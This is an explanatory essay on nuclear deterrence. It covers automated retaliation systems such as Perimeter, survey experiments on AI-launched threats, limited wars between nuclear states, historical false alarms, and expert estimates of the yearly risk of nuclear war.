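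Kahn used the doomsday machine to test what people wanted from a deterrent, not to recommend building one. It would be frightening, almost certain to respond and perhaps cheap, so anyone who cared only about making deterrence as strong as possible should have liked it. Kahn reported that nearly everyone rejected it. A fault or a misjudgment would kill everybody, and nobody could limit the damage afterwards.

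Ellsberg later argued that the United States and Russia had built doomsday machines anyway. According to 80,000 Hours, he thought the smoke from a full attack by either country would starve most of the attacker's own people even without retaliation. If the disputed climate estimates behind this claim are right, part of the credibility problem disappears, because the attacker would suffer without anyone having to decide to retaliate.

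The Soviet Union did build a system, called Perimeter, that automated part of the decision to retaliate. Western writers often call it Dead Hand. According to *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2026), once someone had activated the system, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether it could still communicate with the leadership. If it could not, it passed the authority to launch to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker.

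In the version described above, Perimeter could not start a nuclear war by itself, although popular accounts sometimes say it could. Someone had to turn it on, and an officer made the final decision. The system's existence is well established, partly because former Soviet officers have described it. There is no good public evidence that Moscow ever put a fully automatic version into service. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still on duty, but outsiders can't check this or find out how much of it has changed since the Cold War.

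Perimeter also had a different purpose from Kahn's machine. It was meant to ensure that the Soviet Union could retaliate if an American attack killed its leaders, so it addressed survival more than credibility. The Soviet government did not announce it during the Cold War, so it could not deter an enemy who didn't know about it. It may have been more useful for calming Soviet leaders, who would have had less reason to fire on an uncertain warning if they knew that retaliation would follow even after their deaths. In 2019 two American writers, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed a similar system for the United States because newer weapons leave a president less time to respond.

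### Testing automated threats

An aggressor could also use automation to make its threats more believable. Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz compare a nuclear crisis to the game of chicken, in which two drivers drive at each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws his steering wheel out of the window wins, as long as the other driver still has one. Giving a computer the authority to launch would be a similar commitment, because it would launch even if doing so were suicidal.

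Schwartz and Horowitz tested this in three survey experiments in Britain. Respondents read about a Russian invasion of Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. In the story, Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version he keeps control of the decision, while in the other an AI system will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect a NATO attack. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed the order, and in the automated version they also confirm that the system is on.

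The table shows how the answers changed when the threat was automated.

| Respondents | Belief that Russia would carry out the threat | Willingness to defy it | Belief that Russia might launch by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | Up 12.3 percentage points | Lower | Up more than 13 points |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | No significant change | Higher |
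| 117 members of parliament, October 2024 | No significant change | Down about 9 points | No significant change |

In the 2023 survey, 20% of those who read about the automated threat strongly opposed defying it, compared with 10.9% of those who read the other version. But 42% to 47% supported defiance, depending on the version. The 2023 text stated explicitly that a computer would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence from the later surveys because a real system might have an override. This may be why the effect on the public's willingness to defy Putin became too small to distinguish from chance.

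The politicians' answers are harder to interpret. They put the chance that Russia would carry out its threat at about 39% in both versions, yet they were less willing to defy the automated one. The theory's main mechanism, that automation makes a threat more believable, can't easily explain this difference. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimate when a computer was involved, or that an unprecedented machine would give them a better excuse to offer voters for backing down. The sample was also small, so the nine-point difference amounts to ten or eleven of the 117 politicians. Each of them read both versions and could see what had changed.

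Automating the nuclear threat did not make the public see Russia as more threatening or want more military spending, although Schwartz and Horowitz had predicted both effects. They suspect that any explicit nuclear threat, automated or not, already pushed those answers close to their limits. An aggressor that automates its threat might therefore provoke little additional backlash, at least in foreign public opinion.

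The surveys also stated that the system was real, but convincing an enemy of this is the hardest part of the problem. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2026) calls the effects "meaningful but modest" and points out that a government would have good reason to bluff, since it could claim to have handed control to a computer and get the benefit without the danger. It could hardly prove the claim by publishing the software, because an enemy might find a weakness in it. Others would also have grounds to doubt the claim because most leaders dislike giving up control.

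The threat might work even if it were only partly believed. If the prize is worth 1 and disaster means a loss of 99, a government should give way once it puts the risk of disaster above 1%. A 5% chance that the machine was real and would fire would be more than enough. But each side might reason this way and announce a machine, and if both machines were real, neither side could back down.

### Promises to keep humans in control

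Most nuclear states have said that they will not automate the decision to use nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) counts seven of the nine: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan, but not Israel or North Korea. Schwartz and Horowitz say that Russia has made no such pledge. The two counts probably differ over what qualifies as a pledge, since Jensen and colleagues include states that have said it "in some form".

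The United States and China also have an informal understanding that humans will make these decisions. Schwartz and Horowitz want more of the nuclear powers to join a legally binding agreement and write the commitment into their own laws. They admit that checking compliance would be extremely difficult and perhaps impossible. A treaty would mainly increase the political damage to a country caught violating it.

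A state could also keep a promise of human control while automating a good deal. Perimeter, as Schwartz and Horowitz describe it, would arguably have complied, because an officer made the final decision. But he would have made it in a bunker, cut off from his government, with little information beyond the system's sensor readings.

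## Fighting that stays below the nuclear threshold

If neither of two nuclear powers would destroy itself over a border province, either one might seize the province and expect to get away with it. The American political scientist Glenn Snyder made this argument in 1965, and later writers called it the stability-instability paradox. *No paradox here?* (Bailo and Goldsmith, 2021) quotes him as writing that "stability in the strategic nuclear balance tends to destabilize the conventional balance."

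Robert Jervis, another American political scientist, objected that a country starting a small war could not be sure of keeping it small. If so, fear of escalation should restrain small wars as well as large ones.

A simplified calculation shows how either of them could be right. Suppose a country wants to seize a mountain ridge worth 1. Without nuclear weapons, attacking carries a 30% chance of a full conventional war in which the country would lose 10, so the expected loss is 3 and it doesn't attack. Now suppose both sides have nuclear weapons, which rule out the full conventional war but add a small risk of a nuclear war in which the country would lose 1,000. If that risk is 0.05%, the expected loss is 0.5 and the ridge is worth taking. If the risk is 1%, the expected loss is 10, and attacking is a worse choice than it was without nuclear weapons.

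The risk probably also depends on the size of the attack. In a 2015 model by Robert Powell, which Bailo and Goldsmith use as their guide, using more force improves the attacker's chance of winning a limited fight but makes nuclear war more likely. A weak but determined country can then start a small fight that its stronger opponent would otherwise crush. Paul Kapur made a similar argument about Pakistan in *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace* (2005). For both writers, Pakistan can attack because India holds back, knowing that a large war might turn nuclear. Snyder's attacker instead expects that the fighting will not turn nuclear.

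These arguments predict different behaviour. Snyder's implies that nuclear rivals will fight more often than they otherwise would, and that the side attacked will feel free to hit back hard with conventional weapons. Jervis's implies that they will fight less and give up useful military options to keep any fighting small. Powell's model predicts more attacks by the weaker side and restraint by the stronger one.

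### The Soviet-Chinese border in 1969

On 2 March 1969 Chinese soldiers ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, a small disputed island in the Ussuri river. Many historians think Mao wanted to discourage Soviet pressure along the border and rally the Chinese public. The Soviet army struck back two weeks later with tanks and rocket artillery. More clashes followed that summer, but neither side tried to advance far into the other's territory.

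In August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked how the United States would react to an attack on China's nuclear sites. The Soviet and Chinese premiers met at Beijing airport on 11 September, and border talks began in October. The serious fighting ended then, but the two countries did not settle this part of the border until 1991, when China got the island.

China had tested its first bomb less than five years earlier and had no missile that could reach Moscow. Its arsenal gave it little protection, so the ambush is poor evidence that a secure deterrent made China bold. But it does show that a huge Soviet arsenal did not prevent a border attack. The nuclear threat later seems to have helped push a frightened Chinese leadership into talks.

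Bailo and Goldsmith note that conflict between China and the Soviet Union was low while only the Soviet Union had the bomb, and rose after China acquired one in 1964. But the two countries were allies for much of the earlier period, and their quarrel over ideology and leadership of the communist world began before China had the bomb.

### Kargil in 1999

In early 1999, a year after India and Pakistan had both tested nuclear weapons, about 1,500 Pakistani soldiers crossed the Line of Control, the de facto border in Kashmir. They occupied heights from which they could threaten India's main supply route to its far north. The four generals who planned the operation expected to hold the ground and use it in bargaining.

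India ordered its forces not to cross the line, so its soldiers had to attack up steep slopes under fire instead of cutting off the Pakistanis from behind. By early July they had driven most of the intruders back. American pressure on Pakistan helped end the conflict that month. The old line was restored, and about 700 people had died.

Negeen Pegahi argues in *Nuclear Weapons Did Not Embolden Pakistan* (War on the Rocks) that the bomb explains neither side's decisions. The Pakistani planners acted "as if they lived in a pre-nuclear, conventional world", according to researchers who interviewed them. One planner, Pervez Musharraf, had promoted a similar operation for years and became head of the army in October 1998. India had responded to a Pakistani attack in 1965 by opening a new front, but that attack involved about 30,000 men and threatened to cut off the whole Kashmir valley. In 1999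 India only wanted the intruders out, and invading Pakistan would not obviously have helped.

In *Nuclear Stability in South Asia*, Sumit Ganguly disagrees, arguing that Pakistan's nuclear arsenal was the most likely reason for India's restraint. India's army chief said the government had held back to win international support. Ganguly doubts this because the same government had defied world opinion by testing nuclear weapons and faced an angry public before an election.

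Bailo and Goldsmith think the available evidence can't settle this. India's restraint did lead to more deaths among its soldiers, as Jervis's argument predicts, but a government seeking foreign support might have accepted those deaths even without a nuclear threat. The evidence that nuclear weapons encouraged the Pakistani attack is weaker, since the planners apparently gave the weapons little thought.

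### India and Pakistan in May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India attacked nine sites that it said militant groups used, four of them in Punjab, Pakistan's most populous province. India said it had avoided Pakistani military bases and did not want further escalation.

That limit lasted three days. Pakistan shot down Indian aircraft, though the two governments disagree about how many, and both sides sent drones across the border. On 10 May India struck several air bases, including one close to Pakistan's army headquarters, and Pakistan attacked bases in India. Pakistani officials announced a meeting of the body that controls the country's nuclear weapons, then said no meeting had taken place. A ceasefire began the same day. President Trump claimed credit for it,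 while India said the two armies had arranged it directly.

Neither country sent in ground forces, and the two governments together acknowledged fewer than 100 deaths on their own sides. *Nuclear Opportunism and Strategic Ceiling*, which discusses the conflicts of 2025, treats conventional war under nuclear deterrence as "a calculated choice" rather than a failure of deterrence. That describes India's opening strikes well, but the exchange on 10 May looks less calculated, because by then each side was reacting to the other within hours.

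India's retaliation against Pakistan has gone further over time. Indian forces stayed on their side of the Line of Control in 1999, raided across it in 2016, bombed a target in undisputed Pakistani territory in 2019 and hit major air bases in 2025. Pakistan had more warheads each time. So Pakistan's nuclear arsenal does not prevent all Indian conventional attacks, though it may still prevent an invasion.

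### Nuclear threats and Western aid to Ukraine

Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 to bring it back under Russian control. Ukraine had no nuclear weapons, but its supporters did, and Vladimir Putin warned anyone who interfered of consequences they had never seen in their history. NATO sent weapons but no combat troops, and refused to enforce a no-fly zone. President Biden said he wanted to avoid a direct war with Russia because it would be a third world war. Russia also held back, and did not bomb the depots in Poland through which most of the weapons passed.

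Western governments then lifted many of their limits one at a time. They agreed to send modern tanks in January 2023 and delivered F-16 fighters in 2024. In November 2024 the United States let Ukraine fire American missiles deep into Russia. Moscow responded by loosening its published conditions for nuclear use and firing a new intermediate-range missile, without a nuclear warhead, at the city of Dnipro. By the end of 2025 the war was still going on, but no one had used nuclear weapons, and Russian and NATO forces had not openly fought each other.

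One interpretation is that Russia was bluffing and Ukrainians died needlessly because of the delays. Another is that Moscow tolerated each step because the aid came slowly. The record doesn't show which is right, because nobody tried sending all the aid at once. But some Russian threats clearly exceeded what Russia was willing to do. In September 2022 Putin declared the Kherson region part of Russia and promised to defend it by every available means. Six weeks later his army abandoned the regional capital. In August 2024 Ukrainian troops invaded Russia's own Kursk region and held part of it for months. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons in either case.

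The war fits Snyder's argument only partly. Russia's arsenal helped keep NATO out, which made the invasion safer for Moscow. But NATO might have stayed out anyway, since a war with the Russian army would have been very destructive even without nuclear weapons.

### Counting wars between nuclear-armed states

Single cases are ambiguous, so researchers also compare many pairs of countries. They treat each pair in each year as one observation and test whether pairs in which both countries have nuclear weapons fight less. *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus, 2009) found support for the stability-instability paradox. Pairs with two nuclear powers were much less likely to fight a war but more likely to have low-level disputes, while pairs with only one nuclear power had more of both.

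The result about war rests on the absence of any wars between two nuclear-armed states in Rauchhaus's data. *Separation and Rare Events* (Beiser-McGrath, 2020) gives the counts from that data, and the rates below are calculated from them. The last row shows how the rate would change if Kargil were counted as a war.

| Pairs of countries | Pair-years | Pair-years with war | Rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
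| All other pairs | 454,814 | 62 | 14 |
| Both nuclear | 805 | 0 | 0 |
| Both nuclear, counting Kargil | 805 | 1 | 124 |

If nuclear weapons had no effect and nuclear pairs fought wars at the same rate as other pairs, we would expect about 0.11 wars in 805 pair-years and a roughly 90% chance of seeing none. Counting Kargil as a war would make the nuclear pairs' war rate appear about nine times that of the other pairs.

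Kargil is also a borderline case of a war. Researchers usually require 1,000 battle deaths for a war, and Pegahi's figure is about 700. Miller's *You Don't Need to Analyze International Conflict by Just Confrontation Onsets* reports that the most widely used dataset of armed disputes treats Kargil as part of a dispute that began in 1993. That dispute reaches about 1,000 deaths only if years of skirmishes are included, and as few as 352 of the deaths occurred in 1999. The dataset lists it as a war for Pakistan but not for India.

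The average rate of war between pairs of countries is a poor guide to how often nuclear powers would have fought without nuclear weapons, because most other pairs resemble Tanzania and Turkey, which have no reason to fight and hardly any means of doing so. India and Pakistan fought three wars between 1947 and 1989, about 500 times the average rate. If all the nuclear pairs had gone to war at 27 times the average rate, the chance of 805 peaceful pair-years would have been about 5%. But many nuclear pairs, such as Britain and France, are allies. Of the 44 nuclear pairs that Bailo and Goldsmith examined, 25 had no armed dispute.

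### Why the two studies disagree

Bell and Miller reanalysed Rauchhaus's data and reached different conclusions about both wars and smaller disputes. Bell and Miller (2015) point out in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* that the earlier estimate implied nuclear pairs were 2.7 million times less likely to fight wars. Bell and Miller (2013) attribute this to a computational error. When one group has no wars, the best-fitting estimate is that war is impossible in that group, and a program that reports a finite number instead can give almost any value. Using methods they considered more suitable, Bell and Miller found no significant difference in the risk of war.

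Such methods need an assumption to replace the missing wars. A common one, in its simplest form, adds half an observation to each cell of the table. Half a war in 805 pair-years is a high rate, so this makes nuclear pairs look about four and a half times as likely to go to war as the others, although they had no wars in the data. Beiser-McGrath recommends a different assumption that avoids this reversal. Rainey (2016), in *Dealing with Separation in Logistic Regression Models*, also warns that the common method can influence the answer more than even a very sceptical researcher would want. Bell and Miller's result therefore leaves open whether there is an effect on war, because the data can't show one.

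The disagreement about small disputes has a simpler cause. Countries tend to build nuclear weapons because they have dangerous enemies, so pairs of nuclear powers would probably quarrel more than average even without the weapons. When Bell and Miller accounted for how often each pair had fought before both had the bomb, they found no extra disputes between nuclear powers.

Bell and Miller found more low-level conflict between nuclear and non-nuclear countries, apparently because new nuclear powers get involved in more places and quarrel with new opponents. Suh (2023), in *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?*, shows that this finding depends heavily on pooling every pair of countries in the world in one analysis.

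Bailo and Goldsmith avoided irrelevant pairs by building an artificial comparison for each rivalry. For India and Pakistan, for example, they combined other pairs of countries into a weighted mixture with a similar record of conflict before 1990, the year to which they date Pakistan's bomb. They then checked whether each real pair fought more than its mixture afterwards. India and Pakistan did, but China and India did not, and neither did the United States and North Korea, although the data for North Korea cover only a few years. Even the result for India and Pakistan is uncertain, because an insurgency began in Kashmir in the late 1980s, and this method can't separate its effect from the bomb's.

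### Which conflicts became rarer

The clearest change is that rivals fight smaller direct wars once both have nuclear weapons. India and Pakistan's 1965 war killed about 7,000 people, and in 1971 India helped split Pakistan in two. Nothing close to either has happened between them since both got the bomb. Other causes may have contributed, since the 1971 war also removed one of their main reasons to fight. But no country tried to conquer a nuclear-armed rival in the direct clashes of 1969, 1999 or 2025.

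Border fighting, sponsorship of insurgents, limited air strikes and proxy wars have continued. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, added indirect conflicts to the usual data and found that pairs of nuclear states were significantly more likely to engage in them. This is the best statistical support for a version of Snyder's argument, in which nuclear rivals shift their conflict to other countries. Nuclear powers also tend to be rich states with interests far from home, which could explain part of the pattern.

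Nuclear weapons also do not reliably protect outlying or occupied land, even from non-nuclear countries. Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli-held territory in 1973, and Argentina invaded the British-held Falkland Islands in 1982. These attacks were unlikely to destroy the nuclear-armed country. Even in Europe, neither NATO nor the Warsaw Pact relied on nuclear threats alone. *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance* notes that both spent enormous sums every year preparing for a conventional assault.

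The nuclear threshold seems to be somewhere between losing a disputed ridge and losing the country, but no government can be sure where. Sood's *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* is part of a project on five India-Pakistan crises, none of which ended in nuclear war. If each crisis had carried a 10% risk of nuclear war, the chance of getting through all five without one would still have been 59%.

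## Accidents, false alarms and the cost of rarer but larger wars

A false warning, a commander firing without permission or a misread signal could start a nuclear war that no government chose. In January 1995 a Russian radar detected a large research rocket launched from Norway. Norway had announced the launch, but the notice apparently never reached the radar operators. President Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase to confer with his commanders. Podvig doubts that he used it (*Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, 2025).

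### The Cuban missile crisis

When the United States blockaded Cuba in October 1962 over the Soviet missiles there, neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev wanted a nuclear war. According to *The use and abuse of the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Radchenko, 2025), Fidel Castro's hint at a nuclear strike horrified Khrushchev. But both leaders had deployed forces they could not closely supervise. On 27 October a Soviet missile crew shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba without Moscow's approval, and another U-2 strayed over Siberia.

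That night American ships and aircraft forced the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface, where it had to recharge its batteries. The Americans did not know that it carried one nuclear torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, was aboard and later described planes passing 20 to 30 metres above the conning tower, searchlights, and more than 300 shells fired past the boat. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, was blinded by the lights and could not tell what was happening.

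The National Security Archive (2022), a Washington group that publishes declassified records, gives one version of what followed. Savitsky thought war had begun and called for an urgent dive and the nuclear torpedo. He could not get below quickly because a signals officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling, not attacking, and calmed Savitsky down. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

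This version comes from Ryurik Ketov, who commanded a different submarine. Vadim Orlov, who was aboard B-59, put the outburst earlier, while the submarine was still underwater. In his account, translated by the National Security Archive, Savitsky consulted Arkhipov and a political officer and then decided to surface. According to Peace News, two other crew members also remembered an order to prepare the torpedo before the submarine surfaced. Arkhipov said in 1997 that a captain in that position could have dived and used his weapons, but he did not say that Savitsky had tried to.

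The testimony is good evidence that a frightened captain considered using the torpedo, but it doesn't show how close he came to firing. A launch would not automatically have led to a wider war, since Kennedy would still have had to decide how to respond. Radchenko agrees with a historian who called the chance of nuclear war from this incident "exceedingly small".

An American invasion of Cuba may have been the greater danger. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *13 days* (2012) reports that most experts think a longer crisis would have led to an invasion and a Soviet nuclear response. American intelligence did not know that warheads were already on the island. Radchenko is less sure that the Soviet response would have been nuclear. A draft order of 8 September would have let the Soviet commander in Cuba use short-range nuclear weapons against a landing, but nobody signed or sent it, and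 on 22 October Moscow prohibited their use. However, Podvig notes that Soviet weapons did not yet have devices to block unauthorized use, so the prohibition depended on Soviet forces obeying it.

Even participants in the Cuban missile crisis disagreed about how dangerous it was. Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war at between one in three and one in two. His adviser McGeorge Bundy later thought the risk of nuclear war might have been as high as one in 100.

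### The Soviet false alarm of September 1983

On the night of 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported the launch of one American missile and, a few minutes later, several more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had his crew check the equipment and software, and they found no fault. But the operators could not see any missiles in the satellite's picture. Petrov also expected a real attack to involve far more missiles, and he knew that the system, in service for less than a year, was unreliable. He reported that the alarm was false.

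An official commission found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting. Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* suggests that the sun, the clouds over the missile fields and the satellite had lined up near the equinox, so that the clouds reflected sunlight toward the satellite.

Podvig thinks nuclear war was extremely unlikely whatever Petrov had done, though popular accounts often credit Petrov with preventing one. The alarm had to pass through the command centres of the early-warning army and the air defence forces before the General Staff could act on it. The leaders would then have issued at most a "preliminary command", which made it physically possible to transmit a launch order. They would have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before ordering a launch.

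A CIA report published by the National Security Archive (2025) contradicts this. It describes a Soviet doctrine of launching on warning and a strong preference for striking first. Podvig's account of the procedure is probably more reliable because it draws on people who worked on the Soviet system, but he acknowledges that hardly any documents are available.

Officers' distrust of their warning equipment was a safeguard. In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent an alert order to about thirty Soviet missile command centres, and all but one recognized the mistake and ignored it. Suppose the chance of a real attack on a given day is 1 in 100,000, and the warning system would certainly detect it but also gives a false alarm once in 1,000 days. An alarm then has about a 1% chance of being real. If engineers make false alarms a hundred times rarer, that chance rises to 50%, so officers have more reason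 to believe the false alarms that remain. If a crisis instead raises the daily chance of attack to 1 in 1,000, an alarm from the original system is also 50% likely to be real.

Since 2020, Russia's published doctrine has allowed it to use nuclear weapons if it has reliable data that missiles are on their way. Podvig thinks Moscow may have said this to keep attackers uncertain, and that its actual procedures have probably changed little.

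### Able Archer 83

Six weeks after Petrov's alarm, NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff rehearsed the move from conventional to nuclear war. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer spying for Britain, later said that the KGB had feared the exercise was cover for a first strike. Many books repeat the claim that the Soviet Union nearly attacked first.

The historian Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn’t*, tested this against East German and Czechoslovak archives and interviews with Soviet officials. East German officers knew the exercise's script in advance, including the simulated nuclear strikes. Czechoslovak military intelligence wrote barely more than a page about it. The Soviet Politburo's next meeting, on 15 November, dealt only with domestic matters. Some Soviet forces went on alert but stood down on 9 November, just as the exercise moved to simulated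 nuclear use, when a real attack would have been most likely.

Miles makes a strong case that Soviet leaders were not about to start a war, but decisions by officers below them could still have been dangerous. According to American intercepts, the Soviet 4th Air Army's alert included "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". Leonard Perroots, the head of intelligence for the US Air Force in Europe, advised against raising the American alert in response. In 1989 he wrote a memo asking what might have happened if the United States had raised it. CIA officials replied that another officer in his position might have recommended an alert, with possibly serious consequences. An official review in 1990 concluded that the United States might have put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger", though the review was written without the Eastern archives that Miles used.

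The State Department published Perroots's memo in an official history in 2021 but has since quietly removed it, according to the National Security Archive. Soviet military and KGB files from 1983 also remain largely closed, so historians cannot say how the Soviet air units would have reacted to an American alert.

### Whether the safeguards worked

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the American political scientist Scott Sagan asked whether organisations can manage nuclear weapons safely for long. Optimists think they can, if leaders put safety first, build in backups, train people well and learn from mistakes. Sagan preferred the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". Perrow argued that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems that leave little time to intervene and whose parts interact in unexpected ways.

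Sagan found many accidents and false alarms in American records. During the Cuban crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, a wiring error set off the wrong alarm, and pilots of nuclear-armed fighters prepared to take off, believing that war had started. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

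Backups can also create dangers. In 1968 a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near an American early-warning radar in Greenland. It had been circling there so that, if Washington lost contact with the radar, the crew could report whether the cause was an attack or a fault.

Sagan also doubted that organisations learn well, because they have reasons to hide or play down their mistakes. Repeated false alarms involving test or training data support his view. On 28 October 1962 an American radar station reported a missile launch from Cuba, partly because operators were running a test tape. In January 1978 a Soviet commander showing off his radar to a visiting party official ran a training programme that simulated a Chinese attack, without telling his superiors. Headquarters cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed impact. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig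 and Postol, 2000) describes how, in November 1979, data from an exercise got into the American warning system and missile crews received notice of a massive Soviet attack. Soviet and American officers could hardly learn from each other's secret mistakes, but the Americans had already made a similar mistake themselves in 1962.

Sagan's critics can reply that someone caught each of these errors. Soviet engineers aimed to make an unauthorized launch about as unlikely as a catastrophic asteroid impact. Radchenko thinks today's safeguards are much better than those of 1962, when Washington and Moscow had no hotline. In autumn 2022, when American officials thought Russia might be preparing to use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine, they quickly contacted the Kremlin with threats and reassurances.

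The record of false alarms caught in time is less reassuring if the safeguards can fail together. If a false alarm has to get past four independent checks, each of which fails one time in ten, only 1 in 10,000 gets through. But suppose 5% of false alarms occur in a severe crisis, when frightened people make each check fail half the time. The average then rises to about 1 in 310, and nearly all the alarms that get through occur in crises. Errors caught in calm periods are therefore weak evidence of how well the checks would work in a crisis.

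### What survival since 1945 shows

Eighty-one years without a nuclear war is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If the risk of one had been 1% every year since 1945, the chance of avoiding it until now would have been 44%. Even at 3.6% a year, the chance would have been 5%.

The evidence may be weaker still because nobody could look back on a war that had killed everyone. Suppose the yearly risk of nuclear war is either 0.1% or 2%, and both seemed equally likely in 1945. The chance of 81 years without nuclear war is 92% if the risk is 0.1% and 19% if it is 2%. Ordinary statistical reasoning therefore raises the probability of the lower risk from 50% to 83%. But if any nuclear war would have killed everyone, all observers in 2026 would see 81 years without one under either risk. Some philosophers conclude that the probability should stay at 50%.

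This conclusion is disputed. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who survives a firing squad of fifty marksmen. The prisoner could not have observed his own death, but he should still suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose. By the same reasoning, survival is ordinary evidence that the risk was low.

Most nuclear wars would leave survivors. If the war would have killed a quarter of humanity, weighting each possible history by the number of people left to observe it gives the safer case a probability of 79%, close to the ordinary answer. For wars of that size, the short record matters more than the missing observers.

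Researchers can learn more from the record by studying near misses as well as the absence of war. Bennett argues that case studies can trace how nuclear use nearly happened. But case studies are less useful for quantifying the risk, as the disagreement between Kennedy and Bundy suggests.

### Estimates of the yearly risk

The largest expert survey is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024). It asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments) how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people before 2045. Participants typically spent nine hours on two surveys and wrote about 4,200 words explaining their answers. The median expert put the chance at 5%, the median superforecaster at 1%, and a sample of the American public at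 10%.

The table compares these answers with earlier surveys that Williams and colleagues collected. The yearly figures for 2024 and the whole last column are calculated from the forecasts.

| Respondents | Event | Median forecast | Risk per year | Chance over 81 years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 experts, 1997 | Use in combat within 50 years | 29% | 0.68% | 42% |
| 79 experts, 2005 | A nuclear attack within 10 years | 20% | 2.2% | 84% |
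| 12 experts, 2022 | A tenth of humanity killed by 2050 | 3.4% | 0.12% | 9% |
| 88 superforecasters, 2022 | A tenth of humanity killed by 2050 | 1.8% | 0.06% | 5% |
| 110 experts, 2024 | At least 10 million killed before 2045 | 5% | 0.25% | 18% |
| 41 superforecasters, 2024 | At least 10 million killed before 2045 | 1% | 0.05% | 4% |

The estimates vary partly because the surveys covered different events, since a single bomb would count in the 2005 survey but not in the later ones. The fivefold gap between the two groups in 2024 must have another cause, because both groups answered the same question. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were soon resolved, so their record is limited evidence that they can predict a rare event over twenty years. The experts know more about the subject, but they may also have chosen it because it worried them. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting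 Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), a pilot study that also compared the two groups, treats the size of such disagreements as a rough guide to the uncertainty.

Survey respondents in 2024 worried more about wars than about isolated accidents. The median participant thought that fighting between Russia and NATO would triple the risk of catastrophe, but that an accidental nuclear explosion would not change it. The median expert thought a secure network for leaders to talk in a crisis would cut the risk by a quarter, and reviews of each country's safeguards against accidental use would cut it by a fifth. The same experts gave each measure only a 15% chance of being adopted.

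A small yearly risk of war adds up. If the risk is r each year, the chance of at least one war in n years is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. At 1% a year, this is 56% over 81 years and 87% over two centuries. Open Nuclear Network's *Atomic Horizons* correctly concludes that this chance keeps growing as long as the weapons exist, but it need not approach certainty if the yearly risk keeps falling. If the yearly risk starts at 1% and halves every decade, the chance of at least one war never exceeds about 18%.

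### Fewer wars, but larger ones

If deterrence makes great wars rarer but much deadlier, it could increase the average number of deaths per year. Suppose that without nuclear weapons, a great war would kill 50 million people every 50 years, an average of 1 million a year. With nuclear weapons, those wars stop, but an occasional nuclear war kills 2 billion. To reduce the average, nuclear war must happen less than once every 2,000 years, or have a yearly risk below 0.05%. If it killed 5 billion, as in the worst famine estimates, it would have to happen less than once every 5,000 years.

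The superforecasters' estimate is at the 0.05% limit, and the experts' is five times higher. But both groups were forecasting any nuclear catastrophe with at least 10 million deaths, and many of those would kill far fewer than 2 billion people. At the experts' rate of 0.25% a year, deterrence saves lives on average if such a catastrophe would kill fewer than 400 million. A war between India and Pakistan might kill fewer than that, but a full war between the United States and Russia probably would not.

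The historical record is too short to show whether the risk of nuclear war is low enough. Ruling out a yearly risk of 0.05% with 95% confidence would take about 6,000 years without a nuclear war.

Even if the yearly risk is probably below the limit, a small chance that the safeguards are much worse than they look can push the average risk above it. Suppose someone is 90% sure that the yearly risk is 0.01% but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 1%. The average is about 0.11%, more than twice the limit, so the expected deaths are about 2.2 million a year.

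The comparison depends heavily on how many conventional wars deterrence prevents. If it prevents only half of them, it saves 500,000 lives a year, and a nuclear war that kills 2 billion must happen less than once in 4,000 years for deterrence to save lives overall. The comparison also leaves out injuries, the cost of the weapons and the freedom of people whom an undeterred aggressor might have conquered. It counts forty wars that kill 50 million each as equal to one that kills 2 billion, although survivors of a smaller war can get help from countries that escaped it. The largest wars might leave no such countries, and if civilization never recovered, the loss would include all the later generations who would have lived in it.

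Countries could also shrink their nuclear arsenals without eliminating them. If this cut the deaths in a nuclear war from 2 billion to 200 million, one such war every 200 years would kill as many people on average as one larger war every 2,000 years. Reducing arsenals could therefore save lives even if it made nuclear war several times more likely.

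## Did nuclear weapons keep the peace after 1945?

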